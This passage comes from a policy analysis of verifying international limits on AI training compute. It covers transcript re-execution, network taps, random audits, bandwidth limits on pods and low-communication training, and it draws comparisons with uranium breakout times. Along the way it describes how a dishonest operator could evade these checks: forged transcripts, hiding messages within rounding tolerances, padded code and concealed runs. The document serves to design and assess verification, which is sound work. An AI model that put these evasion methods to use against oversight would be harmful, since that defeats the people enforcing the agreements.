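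All these figures hold only if the declared work actually ran. An operator who could declare fake jobs would be able to use the energy and chip time assigned to them for other work. Inspectors therefore need a way to check the declarations.

### Snapshots and training transcripts

Re-execution means rerunning a recorded piece of declared computing on trusted machines to see whether the result matches. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to do this for training. The chips' built-in software would pause each chip at random moments and copy the part of the model held in its memory. The moments would be random because an operator who knew them in advance could load different weights just before each copy.

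The operator would keep these snapshots, and the verifier would receive only a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the data. The hash reveals practically nothing about large, unpredictable data such as weights, but nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same code. When the operator later produces a snapshot, the verifier can compute its hash and confirm that the snapshot has not changed.

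A snapshot is only a long list of numbers, so the operator would also keep a training transcript to show how they were produced. The transcript would contain the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (complete copies of the weights) saved during the run. Following an accurate transcript should reproduce the weights in the snapshot.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. The verifier would instead choose random pairs of neighboring checkpoints and repeat only the steps between them. This would happen on a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The segment passes if

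‖*W*′ − *W*‖ < *ε*

where *W* is the later checkpoint in the transcript, *W*′ is the result of the repeated training, and *ε* is a small allowance for rounding differences. The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights.

Inspectors can use a genuine transcript to determine how much computing was done and what data the model learned from. They can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the number of tokens. The verifier could run programs inside the trusted cluster to check the data for forbidden material without seeing it.

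Inspectors would also have to examine some chips in person to check that nobody had tampered with the logging. Shavit calculated how many they would have to examine for a 90% chance of catching at least one chip from a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. If an owner had 100,000 chips and the run used 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to occupy about 4,000 of the chips for a year, inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year. A run the size of GPT-3's, an OpenAI model from 2020, would involve so few chips that they would have to examine 24,300.

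Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations among 10 million chips worldwide, assuming each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

However, the proposal has a large gap. AI chips also run other heavy computing, such as climate models, which the logging software cannot easily distinguish from AI training. Shavit concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solved this problem. An operator could use the exempt chips for a forbidden training run. Many older chips also lack the security features that the logging needs.

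### Recording what enters and leaves

A newer design doesn't require trustworthy AI chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording the data that travels between the chips and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. Inspectors install a network tap, a device that copies passing data, on every cable connecting a group of AI servers to the outside.
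2. The tap computes hashes of the data and sends only those to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and a list of the jobs that produced it.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to an isolated auditing system inside the data center.
4. Three small computer clusters, chosen separately by the operator, the verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes and run the job again.
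5. If all three clusters agree, a very short verdict leaves the auditing system.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could prepare accurate records for those and falsify the rest. Other recent systems for verifying training also require the operator to commit first. *SciCheck* (2026) records hashes of the checkpoints, then selects segments to check using a random number generated after the operator commits. *OVIG* (2026) does much the same.

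An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the data matches but the repeated job gives a different result, the operator may have lied, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation, but does not settle how such cases should be investigated.

Taps are easier to use for inference than for training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers on its own, so the taps need to record little more than prompts, answers and files. For training, inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster internal connections that carry gradients. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware.

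The cables also carry ordinary traffic, such as logins, file transfers and messages that coordinate the servers. The operator could hide the results of secret work in any of this data that the auditing system can't reproduce. Cankaya asks outside experts whether operators could make nearly all outgoing traffic reproducible.

The taps also can't directly detect a hidden job whose results haven't left the servers. Inspectors might address this by filling all the unused memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A server with no free memory has nowhere to keep a second model. Filling the fast memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, though, so inspectors could do it only occasionally.

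### What random checks can catch

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip data center carries out a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run and records it as customer inference. The run takes up 3.2% of the year's capacity. If the records account for all the capacity and each covers the same amount of computing, 3.2% of them are false. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one false record is

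1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *p* is the share of false records. With 100 checks, it is 1 − 0.968<sup>100</sup>, or about 96%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 100 checks would work equally well for a million records or a billion. A power meter couldn't rule out this run even under the strictest conditions in the study.

Random checks find false records but not missing ones, so an operator could leave the hidden run out of the records and claim that the chips were idle or working slowly. Inspectors would again have to account for the apparently unused capacity, and for that they would need the power meter, the memory tests or a good estimate of how fast the declared jobs should run.

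Random checks are also likely to miss a false transcript if very few of its segments are false. An operator could join the first half of one real training run to the second half of another, and every segment would be genuine except the one at the join. If the transcript had 1,500 segments, 100 random checks would have only a 7% chance of including the false one. Baker and colleagues suggest also running a test that takes little computing on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

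### Forged transcripts

The operator could also try to invent a transcript that leads to the right weights. For example, it could claim that a snapshot from late in training was the random starting point of a new run. To prevent this, Shavit would require developers to use a known program to generate their starting weights from a short number, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

More elaborate forgeries are harder to rule out because the operator knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Researchers have broken the first published method for checking transcripts, and Shavit found no replacement with proven security.

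Baker and colleagues have since collected further tests. A verifier could require the training data to be in random order, which would defeat forgeries that need a particular order. It could also check that each checkpoint has memorized some of the data it was supposedly trained on last, as real models tend to. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments. Reinforcement learning weakens some of the defenses, because a developer can't commit to or shuffle data that the model hasn't generated yet.

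Inspectors also need to check the code. A program presented as training code could copy finished weights that the operator had hidden in the data. It would give the same result every time, so re-execution alone wouldn't expose it.

An operator could also exaggerate how much computing a real job needed. It might declare the same job twice, or submit code padded with pointless calculations that it never ran. The extra operations would hide a gap in the compute balance, much as overstated tails can hide one in a uranium balance. Inspectors could check for duplicate jobs fairly easily. Baker and colleagues think the pointless calculations would be the hardest kind of exaggeration to detect.

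### When honest machines disagree

Even an honest operator may not get exactly the same result when repeating a computation. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Different chips and software versions add numbers in different orders, and the same chip can change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once.

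The usual solution is to accept small differences between the original and repeated results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), for example, describes a method that repeats selected blocks of fine-tuning or inference and accepts results within a set tolerance. But a cheater can use the tolerance to hide a message in the output or to conceal extra work that slightly changes the rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors can often check inference without allowing for small differences between results. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, the weights, the software, the way the work was divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests handled together) stayed the same. Only the batch size normally changes while a model is in service, and recording it takes one number per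 step.

The exceptions came from operations in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced these operations to particular software for models with compressed weights, and found that switching software fixed the problem in one such model.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, and used it to reproduce a 4-billion-weight model. In one test of the model's most complicated component, all 71 million intermediate values matched exactly. Inspectors may also be able to tell from the rounding that an operator used different software or handled more requests than it declared.

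Cankaya did not test training. The backward pass often adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has described using them, but nobody has shown that a verifier can reproduce a large training run bit for bit on different hardware.

### What the checks would cost

Re-running inference takes little computing because each request is small. Cankaya considers a daily check of 50 batches with 64 requests each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That takes about 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which three server processors could perform in a day. Imitating another chip's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating AI chips would multiply it by about 10,000. Cankaya's program imitates only the rounding, so it should need less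 computing than that, but the tenfold figure is still a rough estimate.

Cankaya calculates that these 3,200 requests would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1% of its records, assuming the false records were scattered. If the operator concentrated them in whole batches, the verifier would effectively be making only 50 independent checks, and the chance would fall to about 5%. Even with this concentration, the chance of catching a falsified run that took up 3.2% of the records would be about 80%.

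Training is much more expensive to check. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier takes 1.5 million steps to train, and one checkpoint takes up about 1.6 terabytes. The operator has to choose how often to save one. In this table, the verifier wants a 95% chance of finding a false segment when 1% of them are false:

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Segments to repeat | Share of the run repeated |
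|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 petabytes | 272 of 1,500 | 18% |
| 100 | 24 petabytes | 297 of 15,000 | 2% |

Shorter segments save computing but need ten times the storage. *SciCheck* avoids much of this extra storage by choosing segments at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data) and letting the operator delete the rest. Large language models may see most of their data only once, so a frontier developer would need to repeat this selection and deletion several times during a single pass. Inspectors would also be unable to return to the deleted segments later with better tests.

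Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept taps and auditing systems that cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitored, and preferably less than 1%. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expect that developing a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Companies already sell taps for monitoring stock exchanges and other networks. A tap for an AI agreement would also have to remove messages hidden in the timing and format of the data, and nobody has yet built a device that does this with fixed circuits instead of reprogrammable software.

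## Could network limits allow inference but block large training runs?

Inspectors who check past computing need records, reruns of the work and some way to account for idle chips. They could avoid part of that effort if the data center were arranged so that a large training run was impractical. They would then check the network, much as inspectors check the pipes in an enrichment plant. The parallel is loose, but a cascade built for reactor fuel can't reach weapons grade in one pass unless someone changes the pipes.

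### The gap in traffic

Copies of a model exchange gradients throughout training, but inference servers hardly need to communicate with each other. An agreement could therefore divide the chips into small groups, or pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. If each copy sends and receives that amount once per training step, and a step lasts about 10 seconds, the traffic is

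2 × 1.34 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second

For inference, they assume a pod of 72 GPUs, each handling about 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per second

They round these to 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>6</sup>, a ratio of 100,000. The step time is a guess, but a tenfold error would still leave a ratio of at least 10,000.

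A device that enforces the limit only has to count bytes, so the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. A network tap for re-execution, by contrast, has to record the content.

### A test with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a prototype from two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, joined by a 100-gigabit link. For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a smaller Mixtral model across both servers. For inference, they generated text, images and five-second videos. A program on each server measured the traffic:

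| Job | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB per second |
| Text generation | About 10 KB per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps between bursts |

One proposal is to limit network traffic to about 1 MB per second. Ordinary training used 2,000 to 3,000 times as much, so an hour's worth of its traffic would take three to four months under the limit. The proposal also includes an alarm for any server that transfers more than 2 GB in an hour, because totals are more reliable than momentary readings.

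Image generation came close to the limit even though the system received only one request every two seconds. At the same rate per GPU, a 72-GPU pod would need 25 MB per second or more. The verifier would therefore have to adjust the limit to the pod's size and the kind of work it does.

Loading a model onto the chips in a practical amount of time would also exceed the limit. At 1 MB per second, the 671-billion-weight model would take about 15 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Alternatively, the operator could load the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, and the server would check that the model was permitted before sending it to the chips.

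The prototype confirms that the gap exists on real hardware, but it is weak evidence about production data centers, which run larger models on many more chips. It also didn't cover research experiments or non-AI work such as weather simulation. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its readings. The project wasn't fully independent of the earlier proposal either, because Scher supervised it.

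### Fixed sets and size-limited pods

The idea goes back to 2024, when Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod in which each chip could connect at high speed only to the others. The chips would test themselves for unauthorized changes, such as altered built-in software or an extra chip, and shut down if they found any.

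A fixed set makes repairs difficult, because chips in large clusters often fail and the manufacturer would need a secure way to admit replacements to a pod. *Agora* (2026) notes that one 54-day training run for Meta's Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faults in GPUs or memory. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip checks the identity of any chip it connects to and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed.

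Both versions need new security features in the chips. Scher and Thiergart's version instead uses separate networking equipment, so operators could install it around existing chips. But inspectors would need access to the building to confirm that no other connections exist, and might have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design by Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, also limits the size of the pods. Each pod would have just enough memory to run the largest permitted model. In Lucid's example, that model has 6 trillion weights and fits in the 13.5 terabytes of fast memory in a rack of 72 GPUs. Lucid sets the limit on the rack's outside connection at 125 MB per second to leave room for heavy use of images. This is 125 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

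The looser limit can work because training needs more memory than inference. Even with a memory-saving method that stores 8 bytes per weight, training a model with 60 trillion weights would take 480 terabytes, the memory of about 36 racks. The developer would have to split each copy of the model across racks, which would then have to exchange intermediate results continually, as well as gradients.

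A router would also assign each incoming request to a random rack from a group of at least 100. This would hardly matter to a customer, but racks training a model together would need to send data to specific racks, and each message would reach the right one at most 1% of the time.

Lucid estimates that these restrictions would make training the 60-trillion-weight model at least 350 times slower. By its figures, a run of about 10<sup>27</sup> operations would normally take 440 racks three months, but under the restrictions it would take 10,000 racks about four years.

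This estimate is tentative because an AI research tool produced the analysis behind it, and nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. It also depends on auditors controlling which racks share a router. Without that control, the slowdown could be as little as 25-fold.

Lucid's proposal has a good answer to the problem of who makes the equipment. Each side could build its own limiter, and the operator could connect the two in series so that all traffic must pass through both.

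### Training that communicates rarely

The main threat to network limits is progress in low-communication training. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each copy of the model trains separately for many steps. The copies then exchange the total change in their weights and combine the results. Developers can also compress what the copies exchange, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits. If the copies exchange data every *H* steps and compress it by a factor of *c*, then

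average traffic = ordinary traffic / (*H* × *c*)

Scher and Thiergart applied this to Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Each 128-chip pod would need about 131 GB per second of bandwidth for ordinary training and 85 KB per second for inference. Based on research already published in 2024, they estimated that low-communication methods could make the exchanges about 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. Training would then need 13.1 MB per second, about 150 times as much as inference instead of 1.5 million times. They therefore suggest a limit of 0.125 MB per second, which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

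Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their prototype, with exchanges every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the training easily, because each exchange caused a burst of 150–200 MB per second.

As a barrier, however, their limit would do much less against DiLoCo than against ordinary training. At about 2 GB per second, the ordinary run must have lasted at least 80 minutes. Sending 100 GB at 1 MB per second would take 28 hours, so if the two runs did the same amount of computing, the limit would slow the DiLoCo version about 20 times. The three proposals compare as follows:

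| Proposal | Limit per pod or server | Model trained | Slowdown of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 0.125 MB per second | 405 billion weights | About 100 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB per second | 8 billion weights | About 20 times |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB per second | 60 trillion weights | At least 350 times |

A 20-fold slowdown would stretch a one-month training run to 20 months. That is a serious obstacle, but better compression could reduce the slowdown.

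Developers have already used such methods on fairly large models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable chips could join and earn rewards for contributing. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, most with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with only 10 billion weights, the figure was 82.1%.

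Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the similarly sized Llama 2, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The comparison isn't controlled, because the training data also differed, but it suggests that communicating rarely during training did not greatly harm performance.

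The participants' connections downloaded at up to 500 megabits per second and uploaded at up to 110, or about 63 and 14 MB per second. Both speeds are above the 1 MB limit but well below Lucid's limit. Lucid's design isn't meant to stop a run like this, since a model of that size fits in one rack.

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, roughly 1/200 of the former US reporting threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet-based runs were about 1/1,000 the size of frontier runs. The internet-based runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted they would catch up this decade.

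Epoch AI expects internet-based training projects to run short of chips, and thinks slow connections are unlikely to hold them back soon. This forecast is only partly reassuring for arms control, because a government or company that broke an agreement might already have the chips.

Low-communication training is less efficient than ordinary training. The original DiLoCo study got good results with 500 steps between exchanges, but its model had only 150 million weights. A later test with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. Using more copies of the model also reduces efficiency. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, and that, by extrapolation, 10,000 copies, a number nobody has tested, would need about six times as much computing as ordinary training.

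Companies also have commercial reasons to improve these methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the methods could help large companies train across several distant data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites.

Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method meant to keep a training run going when chips fail. The method divides the chips into groups that don't wait for one another. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. In real experiments with thousands of chips, the models performed about as well as those trained normally.

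Researchers are still working to reduce the communication that training requires. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, November 2026) reported better results with less communication than the decentralized methods used for comparison. Any agreement would need a way to tighten its network limits as methods improved, but the limits couldn't go below what inference needs.

### Work that fits inside a pod

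A network limit does not prevent training inside a single pod. By Lucid's figures, a 72-GPU rack could perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, just under the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A pod eight times as large could complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in about 17 months. If models grow and operators need larger pods to serve them, each pod will also be able to do more training.

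Lucid's extra protection applies only to models larger than those the pods are built to serve. The 671-billion-weight model would fit in one of its racks even during training. Developers can also make models more capable without making them larger, so a ban on larger models could miss important advances.

Reinforcement learning is another weak point of network limits, because much of it is inference. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model trained this way over the internet, the machines generating attempts at tasks used four times as much computing as those doing the training. The generating machines could also work with weights several steps out of date.

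A strict limit would still slow the delivery of new weights. At 1 MB per second, a 32-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight would take about 18 hours to reach each pod. The rules for loading models therefore matter, because allowing frequent fast transfers would be convenient for honest operators but would also make reinforcement learning easier.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether network limits would work against reinforcement learning, or against fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. The limits would not stop a developer from generating synthetic data. Scher and Thiergart warn that this could become the most expensive part of training, and all of it could happen inside pods that comply with the rules.

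### The burden on legitimate users

Text services could probably adapt to network limits without much trouble. Image and video services need more capacity, and Scher and Thiergart suggest confining them to certain pods with extra oversight.

Lucid's design would require larger changes. AI agents often search the web or run code, but its pods could only receive requests and return answers, so other machines would have to do those tasks and send back the results. A server also normally saves its calculations from earlier in a conversation, but random routing would probably send the next message to a different rack, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Lucid expects random routing to slow the service under heavy load but has not yet measured by how much.

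Research would suffer most, because engineers training and debugging new models need fast connections and frequent software changes, which these pods would not allow. Most research computing goes to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so developers would want to keep some ordinary clusters, and inspectors would have to check those another way.

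## How quickly could civilian facilities be switched to the prohibited use?

An ordinary research cluster could begin a forbidden training run as soon as engineers loaded the software. Inspectors would have to notice the run, and their governments would have to act, before it finished. Inspectors at enrichment plants have the same problem. In both cases, the time available to respond depends on the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get enough of the prohibited product after deciding to break the limits.

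### Separative work

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes far less work than getting it to 60% in the first place, so percentage points are a poor measure of effort. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, the physicist Paul Dirac first treated this problem in 1941, by giving the gas a value that depends on its composition:

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

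where *x* is the fraction of U-235. The value is zero for an equal mixture of U-235 and U-238 and rises as the gas gets purer in either one. It is 4.87 for natural uranium, which is almost pure U-238, 0.08 at 60% enrichment and 1.76 at 90%.

An enrichment plant turns its feed into product and waste that have a higher total value. The increase is the separative work, measured in separative work units (SWU):

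SWU = *P* × *V*(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *W* × *V*(*x*<sub>W</sub>) − *F* × *V*(*x*<sub>F</sub>)

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of uranium in the product, waste and feed, as in the material balance. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that separative work is proportional to the total flow of material inside an ideal cascade, and therefore to the energy and equipment that enrichment requires.

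Suppose an operator wants 25 kg of uranium at 90%, roughly enough for one bomb. (A full significant quantity would be 28 kg and take about a tenth more work.) Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% U-235 in the waste, the operator needs 5,456 kg of feed:

25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,800 SWU

Starting from uranium at 60% and leaving 20% in the waste, the operator needs only 44 kg of feed:

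25 × 1.758 + 18.75 × 0.832 − 43.75 × 0.081 ≈ 56 SWU

Starting from 60% uranium takes about 1/86 as much work as starting from natural uranium, mainly because there is so much less material to process. Each kilogram of product requires 218 kg of natural uranium but less than 2 kg of 60% uranium. Making the 44 kg of 60% uranium would already have taken about 5,500 SWU, or 99% of the total work. No commercial plant would discard uranium at 20%, but an operator in a hurry might, because recovering more of the U-235 would take extra work.

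### From work to time

Dividing the separative work by a plant's yearly capacity gives a first estimate of the time. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, put Iran's installed capacity in late 2024 at about 52,900 SWU a year. This table divides the work for 25 kg of 90% uranium by that capacity and compares the result with their own estimates:

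| Starting material | Enrichment of waste | Feed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Simple division | Albright and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,456 | 4,820 | 33 days | About 5.5 months |
| 5% | 0.71% | 520 | 1,080 | 7 days | About 1.5 months |
| 20% | 5% | 142 | 235 | 39 hours | Not given |
| 60% | 20% | 44 | 56 | 9 hours | One week or less |

The published times are much longer than those from simple division, which assumes that every installed centrifuge starts work immediately in a perfectly arranged cascade. Only about 31,400 SWU a year of Iran's capacity was enriching uranium at the time, and its cascades had a fixed number of stages. Operators would also have needed time to connect pipes and move cylinders. The formula is closer to the published estimates when used to compare starting materials. Starting with natural uranium takes 4.5 times as long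 as starting with 5% uranium according to the formula, and 3.7 times as long according to the published estimates.

The estimate of a week or less assumes Iran would use only four advanced cascades and part of its stock of 60% enriched uranium. Completing 56 SWU of enrichment in a week requires a capacity of about 2,900 SWU a year, less than 6% of what Iran had installed.

### Estimates for Iran

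The 2015 nuclear deal limited both Iran's uranium stock and its number of centrifuges because more of either could shorten the breakout time. The permitted stock was too small for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. If each of its 5,060 old centrifuges did one SWU a year, a round figure for that type, they would have taken about 11 months to do the 4,800 SWU needed. The official American estimate was at least a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

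The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) follows the estimates from before the deal until Iran began to exceed its limits. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from an American think tank, describes the intelligence assessments before the June 2025 strikes. Together with Albright's figures, they show how far the time fell:

| Period | Time to material for one bomb | Main assumptions | Reported by |
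|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | Over 10,000 old centrifuges; about 200 kg of 20% uranium | Arms Control Association |
| While Iran kept to the 2015 deal | At least 12 months | Permitted stock and centrifuges; declared plants only | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | 1,088 kg of uranium at 2–4.5%; uncertain performance of newer centrifuges | Arms Control Association |
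| November 2024 | One week or less | Part of the 60% stock; four advanced cascades | Albright and colleagues |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency; assumptions not given | Congressional Research Service |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | 1–2 weeks | US intelligence; assumptions not given | CSIS |

The last three estimates agree closely, considering that analysts have to guess how well new centrifuges perform, how many would break, how quickly operators could reconnect the cascades and how much uranium they would waste. These guesses matter less when the starting uranium is already enriched to 60%, because so little enrichment work remains.

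Albright's group calculated that, in late 2024, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for almost ten weapons in a month. Its stock of 60% uranium more than doubled between then and the strikes. The additional uranium could hardly have shortened the time Iran needed to produce enough for a first bomb. It mainly increased the number of further bombs Iran could produce enough uranium for.

American officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the 2015 nuclear deal would not have restored Iran's full one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. A state keeps that experience even if it gives up its uranium and dismantles its machines.

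### What breakout time leaves out

All these estimates cover only the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for a bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core and build the core into a working explosive device. In 2022 a State Department official estimated that this would take about a year. In 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley, said "several months", without explaining his assumptions. According to CSIS, US intelligence later expected a deliverable weapon to take at least three months, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Much of the difference depends on whether the weapon has to fit on a missile.

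Weaponization could run alongside enrichment, so when the deal was signed, American analysts expected each to take about a year and the whole project to take about a year too. Once enrichment took only a week, weaponization accounted for nearly all of the total time. The time needed to enrich enough material for a bomb is still a useful measure because weaponization is easier to hide from inspectors, as the Arms Control Association notes.

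The association also doubts that a state would risk war for a single untested bomb. This objection was stronger when Iran had little enriched uranium. A state that can enrich enough uranium for almost ten weapons in a month has little need to choose between moving quickly and building several.

Breakout time also measures only what a state could do. Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a few months between 2019 and 2020, yet the State Department saw no sign that it had decided to build a weapon. Iran was exceeding the limits openly, and the association interpreted this as pressure for sanctions relief.

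The assumption that enrichment would take place in declared plants is harder to defend. American intelligence long considered a secret plant the more likely route, though the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether that is still its view. To do 56 SWU in a month, a plant would need a capacity of about 680 SWU a year, just over 1% of what Iran had in late 2024. A stock of highly enriched uranium therefore makes a small secret plant much more useful.

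The other assumption, that the equipment is intact, no longer holds after the strikes. Iran Watch argues that any future attempt to build a bomb quickly would more likely take place at a secret site, where Iran would first have to install centrifuges. The surviving centrifuges and uranium are still unverified, so the earlier figure of about a week can't be used as a current estimate. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

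### The same calculation for a training run

The time for a training run is

time = operations required / (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization)

where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a utilization of 40%, this gives

10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

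Newer chips would be much faster. Lucid Computing's figures for a 72-GPU rack imply about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second per GPU, ten times as many as in the example. These are the resulting times for 100,000 chips of each kind, as rough calculations and not published estimates:

| Size of run (operations) | Chips in the example | Chips at Lucid's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> (European threshold) | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
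| 10<sup>26</sup> (former American threshold) | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 9.5 months | 29 days |

On the faster chips, a developer could do the computing for most of this year's Claude models in less than three days, if McCandlish is right that they took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The shortest times are probably underestimates, because training steps must run in sequence and chips become less efficient when developers spread each step across too many of them.

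A fixed computing threshold gives inspectors less time every year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing used to train frontier models grew 4.8-fold a year, while the amount a run could do in one year grew 3.2-fold a year. Developers made up part of the difference by training for longer. If the 3.2-fold growth continued, a run that takes 29 days now would take nine days on a typical frontier cluster next year and under three days the year after.

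A smaller hidden site would be slower but still dangerous. Each of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart worry about would take 19 months to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations with the example's chips, or 58 days with the faster ones.

### Rewiring, data and staff

Goldston and colleagues expected the new plumbing to be a slow part of a breakout at an enrichment plant, and a training cluster needs nothing comparable. Its chips already have fast connections, and a company that trains models already has the data, code and engineers. The company would have to move customers' work elsewhere, load the software and test it. These steps might take hours or days.

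A data center designed only for inference would take longer to convert, especially if it used the network limits described earlier. Workers would have to install fast connections between the pods, and the operator might need engineers from another company. Adding cables to a finished building should take less time than constructing one, so construction times give a rough upper limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest frontier data center build so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months.

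If the rewiring took a month, a three-day breakout would take 33 days. The operator would spend most of that time on physical work that inspectors could see before any training began, much as they can see new pipes in a cascade hall. Network limits could therefore be worth having even if a determined operator could remove them.

A government using seized chips or inexperienced staff could face much longer delays, because large training runs often fail and diagnosing the faults takes skill. As with Iran's centrifuges, experience would shorten the breakout, and an agreement couldn't remove that experience.

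### Trained weights as a head start

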